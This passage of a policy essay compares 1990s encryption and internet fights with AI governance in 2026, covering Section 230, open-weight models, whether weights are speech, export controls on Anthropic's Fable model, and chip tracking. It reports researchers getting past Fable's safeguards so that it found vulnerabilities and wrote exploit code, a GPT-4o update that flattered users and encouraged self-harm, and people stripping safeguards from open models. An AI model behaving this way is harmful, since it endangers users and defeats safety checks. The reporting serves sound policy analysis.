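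Ardia also asked how the same defendants would have fared under the old law of publishers and distributors. In more than half of the cases, the court mentioned no sign that the company had known about the material or edited it, so the company might well have won anyway. Overall, the difference between the two sets of predicted outcomes was not statistically significant. This seems to undercut both camps, since a law that changed few results could not have saved or ruined the internet. But Ardia warns that judges had little reason to record what a company knew when Section 230 made that knowledge irrelevant, so he probably understates how many would have been liable under the old law.

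The averages are also a poor guide to the cases that matter most to Carson. More than half of the decisions concerned defamation or similar claims. For negligence and product liability, the claims that bereaved parents usually bring, the share barred was at or near 100%. Ardia's data can't include families whose lawyers told them not to bother suing.

Plaintiffs could still sue whoever wrote the post, and in 56% of the cases they did. Courts held the writer liable in only 16% of those, slightly more often than in an older study of libel suits against the media. In 55% of the cases the disputed material was no longer online by mid-2009, sometimes because the whole website had closed.

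The Internet Association (2020), a trade group for internet companies and so an interested party, later reviewed more than 500 decisions and reported that Section 230 was the main basis for the ruling in only 42%. It presented this as proof that the law does not give blanket immunity. The researchers had followed citations from case to case and then used free search engines. Goldman (2020), who also defends the law, estimates in *Comments on the Internet Association's Empirical Study of Section 230 Cases* that they found fewer than half of the relevant cases.

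The Association found that when courts protect a company for moderating, they usually rely on the part of the law that Carson would repeal, and seldom on the good-faith part that he would keep. His repeal could therefore weaken the protection for moderators that he calls very reasonable, unless judges began to rely more on the good-faith part.

The evidence on small firms is thinner. The Association found newspapers, libraries, bloggers and soccer parents among the law's users, so it doesn't protect only large companies. The *Primer* from Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, draws on interviews with lawyers and reports that defending even a frivolous claim can cost more than an early-stage company is worth. Section 230 doesn't always prevent these costs. Allnurses.com, a forum for nurses, won under the law in 2020 after six years of litigation. These cases show that lawsuits can ruin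 small companies, and Veoh shows that winning may not save them. But nobody in this debate has measured how many small sites exist because of Section 230, or how many competitors the big platforms would face without it.

### Whether anyone could correct it

Carson's argument for acting early rests on his claim that Section 230 proved almost impossible to correct. Congress certainly struggled to change it. Zaher's undergraduate thesis, *26 Words* (2021), counts more than 26 attempts to amend, replace or repeal the law in the 2019–20 Congress alone. At the time of the hearing, Congress had not changed the law for nearly eight years.

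The courts did better. A week after Carson testified, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) also reported a separate $375 million verdict against Meta in New Mexico. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), the plaintiff's lawyers in Los Angeles avoided Section 230 by attacking endless scrolling, automatic playback and constant notifications, and they compared the apps to a "digital casino". The judge refused in June to overturn the Los Angeles verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)), and both companies have appealed (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)). Goldman regards the trend as dangerous in *Five Decisions Illustrate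 How Section 230 Is Fading Fast*, and the fact that a critic acknowledges it suggests that it is real.

So "uncorrectable" is too strong, although a correction that took almost thirty years is little comfort to the families in the hearing room. The verdicts also help Carson because they came from state trials, and the Los Angeles jury applied ordinary negligence law, which he fears Congress will set aside for AI.

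Some lawmakers have begun to offer the kind of exchange Carson asked for. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have displaced state AI laws for three years, whereas Section 230 never had an expiry date (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). That month the White House offered Congress a children's online safety law and protections against AI imitations of real people in return for blocking state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026). In September Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That bill would meet Carson's main condition on paper. He would still want to know whether an injured family could enforce the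 duty in court, because if only a federal agency could, families would depend on the government to act.

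## The case against borrowing from earlier fights

EFF and Carson draw opposite lessons from the 1990s, but both assume that the 1990s are a good guide to AI. Some critics doubt this because they think AI models differ too much from programs, songs and websites for the old lessons to carry over. Others are more concerned with the vocabulary. They think companies call their models "open" because people remember the free software movement fondly, and that the word draws attention away from who owns the data and the computers and who has the customers.

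### Why AI might be different in kind

Nobody can read a model's weights and work out what the model will do, the way any competent programmer could with PGP's source code. Developers learn what a model can do by testing it after training, and the tests miss some abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, concludes that even developers often can't predict which abilities a model will acquire. Several developers recently added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

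*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the other differences. Stephen Casper, who led the team, is a safety researcher at MIT and sells no models, though one co-author works at Hugging Face. The paper compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI switched back to the old version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month, because nobody can recall the copies.

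Nobody can supervise the copies of an open model. People who run them can leave out the filters that companies put around closed models to catch dangerous requests. People have already stripped the safeguards from thousands of open text models, and altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Casper and colleagues also describe the benefits. Open weights spread power and let outsiders do research. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, for example, independent safety researchers could study a model close to the best. The paper also treats the dangers as something developers may be able to fix. One promising idea is to remove hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Several teams greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological weapons this way, and in one case the filtering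 used less than 1% as much computing power as training. But another team found that filtering didn't work on gpt-oss, so it is too early to say whether developers can make a strong open model safe.

### Amodei's post

On 27 July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to an open letter that Microsoft had published three days earlier. The letter starts with the programmers of the 1980s, whom Amodei does not discuss. In his post, he asks what a model can do, who might misuse it and whether anyone could take it back.

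Reports at the time suggested that American officials might stop US companies from using Chinese open models, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that the company had never asked for one, and he called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good".

His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger models than America's and use them to dominate other countries or repress its own people. Open weights have little effect on that risk, since the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret. His secondary fear is that people will use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will have goals their makers didn't intend. Open weights do affect these risks, for the reasons Casper gives, but a ban on use by American businesses wouldn't help, because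 the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate ones.

Amodei proposes three measures:

1. Keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and crack down on smuggling. He believes China can't overtake American models with the chips it makes itself.
2. Act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the best American models using far fewer chips.
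3. Require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to go through tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

Only the third measure is specific to open weights, since the other two would matter nearly as much if every model were closed.

Amodei disagrees most sharply with the letter over who gains when everyone has a strong model. The signatories expect defenders to gain more than attackers, but Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely to gain more. In biology, for example, he argues that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily available materials, while protecting a population takes years, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. He wants testing to settle the question.

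Testing can show that a model would help someone make a virus, but not whether defenders will gain more overall, because that also depends on vaccine factories and hospitals. Mandatory testing is also in tension with Amodei's opposition to banning open models as a category. A closed model could pass because of the filters around it, while the same model with open weights could fail because users could remove them. A strict test could therefore keep the strongest open models off the internet. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) accepts that consequence. It proposes tiers of release tied to safety tests and would hold back any model that fails them.

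The tests would also have to cover China, as Amodei admits. He thinks Beijing might cooperate on biological weapons because a pandemic would hurt China too.

The idea of such a regulator has had a mixed reception in the United States. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called it "a DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for their queues. Fortune replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Amodei again asked Congress to regulate leading AI developers in December, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

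### Every technology looked new once

A sceptic can answer that every technology seemed unprecedented to the people who first argued about it. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) think AI is different, but in *The Digital Gorilla* they find the same conflict between innovation and safety in earlier debates. Critics of the drug-testing rules Congress passed in 1962 complained of a "drug lag" that kept good medicines from patients. Early nuclear policymakers tried to reconcile cheap energy with the fear of accidents. The net-neutrality dispute, over whether internet providers must treat all traffic equally, set free expression against investment in broadband.

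Some of the properties that worry Amodei are old, too. Nobody could recall PGP once it had crossed a border, and the same is true of any popular program. The damage that one such copy could do would be new. That is an empirical claim, and a list of past panics can't refute it. Past cases are also mixed, because governments did decide that nuclear materials needed special rules, and few people now think that was a mistake.

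A better reply is that open models can help defenders. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), written a few days before Amodei's post, argues that billions of devices need protection and that a $200-a-month subscription can't provide it. Open models running locally could check emails for fraud and review logs for signs of a break-in. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, seems to agree, since it released the defensive systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source. However, these examples all come from computer security, where a defender can fix a flaw with a software update, so they don't address the case of a biological virus.

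Stout and Amodei agree about distillation more than they appear to. Both object to how Chinese companies allegedly got the data, and neither wants to ban the resulting weights. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Amodei wants the government to deter this. Stout thinks the companies running the models can detect it earlier and more cheaply, and that shielding them from open competitors would reduce their incentive to try. He considers chip controls mostly "expensive speed bumps", because they push Chinese firms to develop replacements.

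### An interested speaker can still be right

Amodei's critics also question his motives. Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and is preparing to go public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The White House has accused Moonshot, a Chinese developer, of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, the open-weight release that set off the July argument. So at least two of Amodei's three measures would hinder Anthropic's competitors. The Next Web, which had called the company's earlier silence on the letter costly, also said that none of this makes the safety case wrong.

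When someone has an interest in a claim, it seems right to check the claim with someone who doesn't share that interest. Casper and colleagues, who don't share Amodei's interest, agree with him on the central properties of open weights, namely that developers can't withdraw or monitor them. Their paper doesn't cover his claims about China and chips, so those need evidence from elsewhere.

The other side has interests as well. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft rents out computers to those who need more. Moonshot also gains from giving away the weights, because it can spread K3 far beyond its own computers while still selling access to the model, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it far too big for most people to run at home.

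### What "open" leaves closed

Some critics think this commercial side matters most. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature* in 2024, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West start by observing that "open" has no agreed meaning in AI. Companies use it for models that people can download under a restrictive licence, and researchers use it for projects that publish everything. People also bring to the word expectations from open-source software, where a programmer with the source code and an ordinary computer had nearly everything they needed.

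Widder, Whittaker and West accept that openness in AI does some good. It can let outsiders inspect a system, reuse it and build on it. They then go through what it takes to make and run a large model, and ask in each case whether an open release shares it:

- Developers often keep the training data secret, so outsiders can't check it or repeat the training.
- Models depend on large numbers of people who label data and grade answers, and publishing weights doesn't supply that workforce.
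- The main software frameworks for building models are open source, but Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow. Each company benefits when outside developers learn to work in ways that suit its own systems.
- Only a few firms have enough computing power to train the largest models, and they rent it to many of the others.

Even if a developer published every file, a rival would still need the data, the workers and the computers. Widder, Whittaker and West conclude that openness alone doesn't break up the concentration of power, and that talk of openness can make it worse by persuading lawmakers that the problem is solved. They are equally suspicious of powerful companies that call open models dangerous, so they don't side with Amodei either. They draw on history too, but dispute the July letter's flattering account of the 1980s. They argue that big companies took over many open-source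 software projects for their own ends, and expect the same in AI.

In *Open Source*, Whittaker (2026), president of the messaging service Signal, calls this "narrative arbitrage". She argues that companies use the reputation of open-source software to promote AI, where openness doesn't bring the same benefits. She grants that an open model is useful to a factory that can't send confidential data to a cloud provider, and Signal itself uses a small open model to blur faces in photographs. But she thinks governments that worry about dependence on America and China are reassured by the word "open" alone.

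The critique appears to apply even to people who run models on their own machines. Lee, Li and Widder tested this in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) by classifying 7,681 changes accepted between March 2023 and March 2026 into llama.cpp, a free program for running open models on ordinary computers. Individual contributors made about 65% of the changes in the early months but only about 30% by 2026, as companies and the project's core team took over more of the work. In February 2026 the core team became employees of the model host Hugging Face. Nvidia's share of the changes to the code for Vulkan, a standard that is supposed to work with any maker's graphics chips, rose from almost nothing to about half, and some of what it added works only on Nvidia's chips.

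This is good evidence that a few companies shape local AI, but weaker evidence that they control it. Accepted changes measure effort, as Lee and colleagues point out. The code also keeps its permissive licence, so if Hugging Face mistreated users, other programmers could still copy the project and continue without it, a protection free software has always relied on.

Lee and colleagues also accept that open models bring real competitive gains. By July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering developers hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) puts the cost of deploying open models at about a sixth that of closed ones, but agrees that data, expertise and computing power still create hierarchies. *Openness in AI and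 downstream governance* (2025) is similarly critical of the leading firms but expects some of the benefits to spill over to others as those firms compete. The OpenRouter rankings make it hard to argue that openness changes little, but much of the business moved from American companies to Chinese ones, which also have computing power that most countries lack.

James Landay of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI has the same complaint but is more hopeful. "Open weights are progress," he told the institute, though he wants fully open models so that scientists can study how they were developed.

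### The analogy trap

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think both that AI is new and that familiar words hide where power lies. Their "analogy trap" is the habit of sorting AI into an existing legal category, such as product, platform or infrastructure. Each category brings its own rules and leaves something out. If AI is treated as a platform, individuals get a right to complain, but the law does little about a system that shifts what a whole society believes. If AI is treated as a product, regulators inspect it when it reaches the market, after its makers have settled the important design choices. Safety rules for nuclear plants and aircraft depend on engineers being able to list the risks beforehand, which is hard for systems that adapt.

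They find several of these categories side by side in the European Union's AI Act. They also point to cryptocurrency, which American authorities treat as property for tax, as a commodity for trading rules and sometimes as a security. That example supports their case less than they suppose, because the authorities can still tax and police cryptocurrency despite the untidy classification, and a thing with several uses may need several sets of rules.

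Their alternative is to treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, next to people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among all four. They say this is about the systems' effects and doesn't make the systems persons. But they also borrow, taking checks and balances from constitutional law and the idea of an actor from how we already treat states and companies. They concede that reasoning by analogy is normal and often succeeds. Someone who shares Whittaker's worries might also object that calling a system an actor takes attention away from the company that owns it.

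### Four questions

If nobody can avoid comparisons, their value depends on whether the new case shares the features that made the old lesson true. People in this debate disagree about four such features, and all four disagreements are about facts.

1. How long can a restriction keep an ability away from people who want it? R Street thinks a few weeks, and Amodei hopes for longer. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months. The UK's AI Security Institute found this year that the gap in cybersecurity has shrunk, as Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the finding is the government's.)
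2. When an ability spreads, do attackers or defenders gain more? Stout and the letter's signatories say defenders, and Amodei fears attackers. The answer may well differ between computer security and biology.
3. Who ends up with the power? Mozilla expects open models to loosen the grip of the largest companies, and Whittaker expects those companies to keep it. EFF and the Authors Guild have the same disagreement over whether developers should pay for training data.
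4. Which mistakes can people correct later? Of those that are hard to undo, EFF points to the ban on breaking digital locks, Carson to Section 230, and Amodei to a dangerous model that anyone can download, which no legislature could repeal.

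## Whether model weights are like encryption code

EFF's claim that code "is still speech" relies on court rulings from around 2000, in cases where programmers sued for the right to publish their code. Those rulings protect less than the phrase suggests. Enforcement has also changed. The US government failed to stop PGP from spreading, but in June 2026 it got two of the world's most capable AI models switched off within hours.

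### What the courts held

As a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission before sharing it, and the department refused permission for both the source code and the paper describing it. He sued, represented by EFF, and a federal trial court ruled that both were speech. The judge compared source code to mathematical and musical notation, and thought that even object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs, was a protected language.

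In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, but more narrowly. The ruling covered only source code, which programmers write partly to share ideas with one another, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not what it expressed. The judges replied that Snuffle's usefulness did not cancel its protection as speech, but they left open how far that principle extended to other programs.

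The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, so the opinion binds no court. The larger group never ruled. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the State Department settled first and let Bernstein post his paper and code. EFF still calls the case a landmark, and other judges have often cited the opinion's reasoning.

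Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. That ruling still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. But the judges sent the case back to a lower court, without striking down the export rules on encryption, to consider whether the government's reasons justified them.

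In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios used the ban on breaking digital locks to sue Eric Corley, a magazine publisher whose website offered a program for decoding the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit appeals court agreed that the First Amendment covered the program's source code but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did and any burden on speech was a side effect.

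The only one of these appeals opinions that overturned a restriction on code has been withdrawn. Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, thinks the claim that "code is speech" overstates a modest point. Bernstein's case shows that writing something in code doesn't stop it from being speech, but a court must still ask whether the government is restricting the code's ideas or its effects. Rozenshtein borrows an example from Orin Kerr, another law professor, who criticised the Junger ruling. The best way to learn how a padlock works is to take one apart, but nobody thinks that makes a padlock speech. If it did, the First Amendment would also protect bank robbery, because robbing a bank teaches people how to do it.

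### Whether weights express anything

Rozenshtein accepts that no clean line separates speech from non-speech, but he places model weights firmly on the non-speech side because people mostly use them to make a machine compute an answer, not to communicate with each other. As an illustration, he prints the source code of a toy model beside its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert can't interpret the weights without running the model or analysing it with other software. That makes weights more like object code, which courts since Bernstein's trial have avoided treating as protected expression.

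He considers the objection that weights could count as data, since they are in a sense a compressed version of the training text. The First Amendment may protect scientific data, and the raw output of a seismograph is just as hard to read as weights are. He answers that people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe the world.

He also allows two exceptions. The first is for cases where blocking weights would stop people from using AI at all. That could violate users' rights, just as a government couldn't ban a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. This would rarely apply, because most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. The second is for people who publish weights to protest regulation. The First Amendment would cover the protest, but the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to silencing the protester and restricted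 no more than necessary.

Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, led a 2024 comment that makes the other side's case. It responded to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency that advises the president, which had asked the public about the risks and benefits of open weights. The comment warned that courts may find that export controls on publishing weights "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". This is a better argument than "code is speech" because it doesn't depend on people being able to read weights directly. Researchers publish weights so that others can check their results, as outside safety researchers did with DeepSeek's R1. Similarly, geneticists need software to interpret a genome but still learn from the genomes their colleagues share.

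Kerr's padlock comparison is a problem for this argument too, since a locksmith also learns from a lock. The scientific claim is probably strongest for a university team that releases a small model alongside a paper, and weakest for a company that releases a product and keeps its training data secret. Most disputes over open weights concern companies.

The newest appeals ruling on code concerns files for 3D-printing guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make an untraceable plastic pistol. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to residents who are not licensed manufacturers, and the company sued. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled for the state. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) accepted that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code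 with no actual or intended expressive use". The company lost because it didn't say enough in its complaint about what its files expressed, and it had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add the missing details. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), in a law journal at the University of Richmond, calls the ruling a new test and a new obstacle.

The company's lawyers want the Supreme Court to reverse the Third Circuit's ruling. Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, argue that the Third and Sixth Circuits ask the same question at different stages. Under *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit case, a court first accepts that code is covered speech, then considers its function when deciding whether the government's restriction is justified. Under the Third Circuit's ruling, a publisher must prove that the code expresses something before the First Amendment applies at all.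 Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, reports that the Court told New Jersey's attorney general in September to respond to the petition. The justices normally ask for a response before they agree to hear a case, so the request means the petition is still under consideration but is only weak evidence that they will hear it.

The outcome could matter more for open weights than anything from the 1990s. Blackman and Flores stress that the gun files do nothing on their own, since making a pistol also takes software, a printer, materials and judgement. Weights also do nothing without chips and a program to run them, so developers of open models can use the argument if it wins. Even under the Third Circuit's test, a developer might do better than Rozenshtein expects by showing that researchers study its weights. But a developer who won First Amendment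 coverage could still lose, as Corley did. A judge would still ask how dangerous the model was, and a government with evidence that it could help someone make a biological weapon would have a stronger reason for restricting it than the film studios had for restricting Corley's code.

### A page, a file and a service

The encryption controls failed partly for a legal reason and partly because algorithms are easy to copy. Anyone with Bernstein's paper could retype Snuffle. PGP was longer, but its source code fit in a book, and foreign mathematicians could write equivalent programs without American help. Any ordinary computer could run all of these programs.

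No one can retype a large model. At a thousand numbers to a page, the 2.8 trillion numbers in Kimi K3 would fill more than five million 500-page books. A developer can therefore keep weights secret unless someone steals them, and a rival who wants the same abilities has to train its own model. Once the developer publishes the weights, however, anyone with a fast home connection can download them. At one byte per number, Kimi K3 is a file of about 2.8 terabytes, which takes a little over six hours to download at one gigabit per second. The comparison with PGP is then nearly exact, except that running a model of that size takes a great deal of specialised hardware, so a government that controls chips keeps some influence over who can use the file.

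A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and nothing in the encryption fights was quite like that. The closest parallel was the telephone network, where the government could at least find the company that operated it.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It exempted open weights and closed models weaker than the best open one. The exemptions made sense because a licence can't keep from foreigners what they can already download, a lesson the rule's drafters seem to have taken from PGP.

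The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule had "stifled American innovation". The rule had also capped chip exports country by country, and much of the objection was to those caps. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, writing about a June 2026 executive order, still expected a replacement. Without one, the government had no published rule for AI models when it next wanted to control some.

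### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed that executive order on 2 June. It set up the voluntary testing scheme and disclaimed any power to make companies get a licence before releasing a model, but didn't mention export controls. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

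Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's findings reached senior officials, and the administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. David Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called export controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading. Anthropic calls the affair a misunderstanding about a minor flaw.

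Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person anywhere access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that other public models could find the same flaws, and that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing anything. The company still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a law with clear procedures.

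Free-market critics also objected to the power. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods by serial number and inspect the buildings that store them. A user of a hosted model can hide behind a foreign or American internet address, and an American can forward the answers. R Street is right about the leaks, and the encryption controls had let too much through, but this order blocked too much. Because Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, a partial ban became a total one.

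R Street shared EFF's suspicion that the government was singling out Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave them some reason for that suspicion when he cited the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

The order also gave Anthropic's foreign competitors a selling point. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, and promoted it as borderless. Sakana offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." Graylin and Rosenwasser regard these launches as responses to the order in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026). Z.ai could not have trained its model in a day, so it can only have changed the advertising and perhaps the release date. Still, foreign encryption firms could make a similar pitch in the 1990s.

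On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). On 26 June a second letter exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Both models were available again the next day, though Mythos only to approved organisations.

Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw and DW reported, tied the decision to promises from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what replaced the order. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, quicker warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research.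 It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a shared scale for the severity of such weaknesses. These commitments are voluntary, but in practice they come close to the licensing that the June executive order disclaimed. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI said it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

It is unclear whether the order was legal. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). But someone who uses a hosted model never receives the weights or the code. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department's export bureau said that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access,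 which suggests that most members thought the bureau lacked that power.

Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, thought the government had a plausible case. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after Bloomberg published the letter, points out that Lutnick restricted the models themselves, not particular answers. He also cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, to justify cutting off every foreigner. Commerce's best remaining argument is that access makes distillation possible. The Harvard essay notes that engineers can also, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving someone object code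 as a deemed export.

Export law controls source code more tightly than object code, and the First Amendment protects it more strongly. If weights are like object code, Rozenshtein's argument makes them poor candidates for constitutional protection, but the government also loses one of its simpler grounds for calling access an export. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay do agree that giving a foreign employee the weights themselves would probably count as releasing technology.

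Commerce lifted the order before any court settled these questions. The episode shows that the government can stop a hosted model everywhere, almost at once, if its developer is an American company that obeys. It is poor evidence that stopping a model keeps dangerous abilities from anyone, because Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all of them reproduced the one exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that finding, but it names the models, so outsiders with the report could repeat the test. The order also provides little evidence about controlling open weights. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, others could have downloaded them before the letter of 12 June.

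### The Clipper Chip and AI chips

Since models need specialised chips, some members of Congress want to track the chips instead. In August 2025 Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compared proposals for built-in controls to the Clipper Chip. The company argued that the Clipper Chip's spare keys created a central weakness that attackers could exploit, that researchers soon found flaws in it, and that the existence of a government backdoor was enough to destroy users' trust. It likened a switch that could disable a chip remotely to a car dealer keeping a remote control for your parking brake.

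This is a good argument against kill switches, but the Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, doesn't require one. It requires companies to verify that advanced AI chips stay where the government has allowed them to go. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a reply from a group that campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the Act as requiring anything that hinders how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

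The group prefers to locate a chip by timing a signal. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip identifies itself and answers, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so an answer within a thousandth of a second must have come from within about 150 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can slow the answer down, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't speed it up. To fake a nearby location, the smuggler would have to copy whatever the chip uses to identify itself. The group says the method can place a chip to within about 50 miles.

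CAIS Action Fund gives three reasons why chip location checks differ from the Clipper Chip. First, they need only a software update, not new hardware in the chip. Second, they reveal where a chip is but not what work it is doing, whereas the Clipper Chip was meant to let officials listen to private calls. Third, companies would keep the location data and tell the government only when they had credible evidence of smuggling, whereas the Clipper Chip used a secret algorithm. The second reason is the most important, because the main objection in 1993 was that the government could read people's messages, and a location check doesn't let anyone do that.

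The group overstates its case in two places, though. It claims that the Act explicitly forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only says the Act doesn't require them. A company could still install one, and a later law could require one. The group also quotes Nvidia as conceding that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Nvidia wrote "optional software features", and the omission matters because a check required by law isn't optional.

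Nvidia's comparison still leaves a worry about trust and about what might come later. Foreign buyers may dislike chips that report their location to an American company, as buyers disliked the Clipper Chip. CAIS Action Fund expects the opposite, because a government that can see where chips go could safely allow more sales abroad. It cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. Nvidia earns money on a chip whoever ends up with it, so its view of the drawbacks calls for caution, but that doesn't make the worry wrong.

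| Point | Encryption in the 1990s | AI in 2026 | Does the comparison work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is publishing it speech? | Two appeals courts said the First Amendment covers source code; a third said so in an opinion it withdrew | Weights are unreadable without software; the Third Circuit asks for proof of expressive use | Undecided, and weaker than the slogan |
| Can anyone recall it after publication? | No | No, for open weights | Holds |
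| Can anyone keep it secret before publication? | Hardly, since others could invent or retype it | Yes, unless someone steals the weights, but rivals can train similar models | Mostly fails |
| Can a government cut off users? | Not once they had a copy | Yes, within hours, for a hosted model from a company that obeys | Fails |
| Do determined users get the ability anyway? | Yes | Some do, after a delay that is shrinking in cybersecurity | Undecided |
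| Do controls help foreign competitors? | Some evidence of lost sales | Competitors advertised their independence at once; lasting losses are harder to show | Probably holds |
| Did the law clearly allow the control? | Officials had listed encryption as a munition | No published rule covered the models | Fails |
| Do chip controls create a way in? | Yes, to private calls | A location check doesn't expose the chip's work; a kill switch would let someone disable the chip | Fails for location checks, holds for kill switches |

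## Whether the case for open-source software holds for open weights

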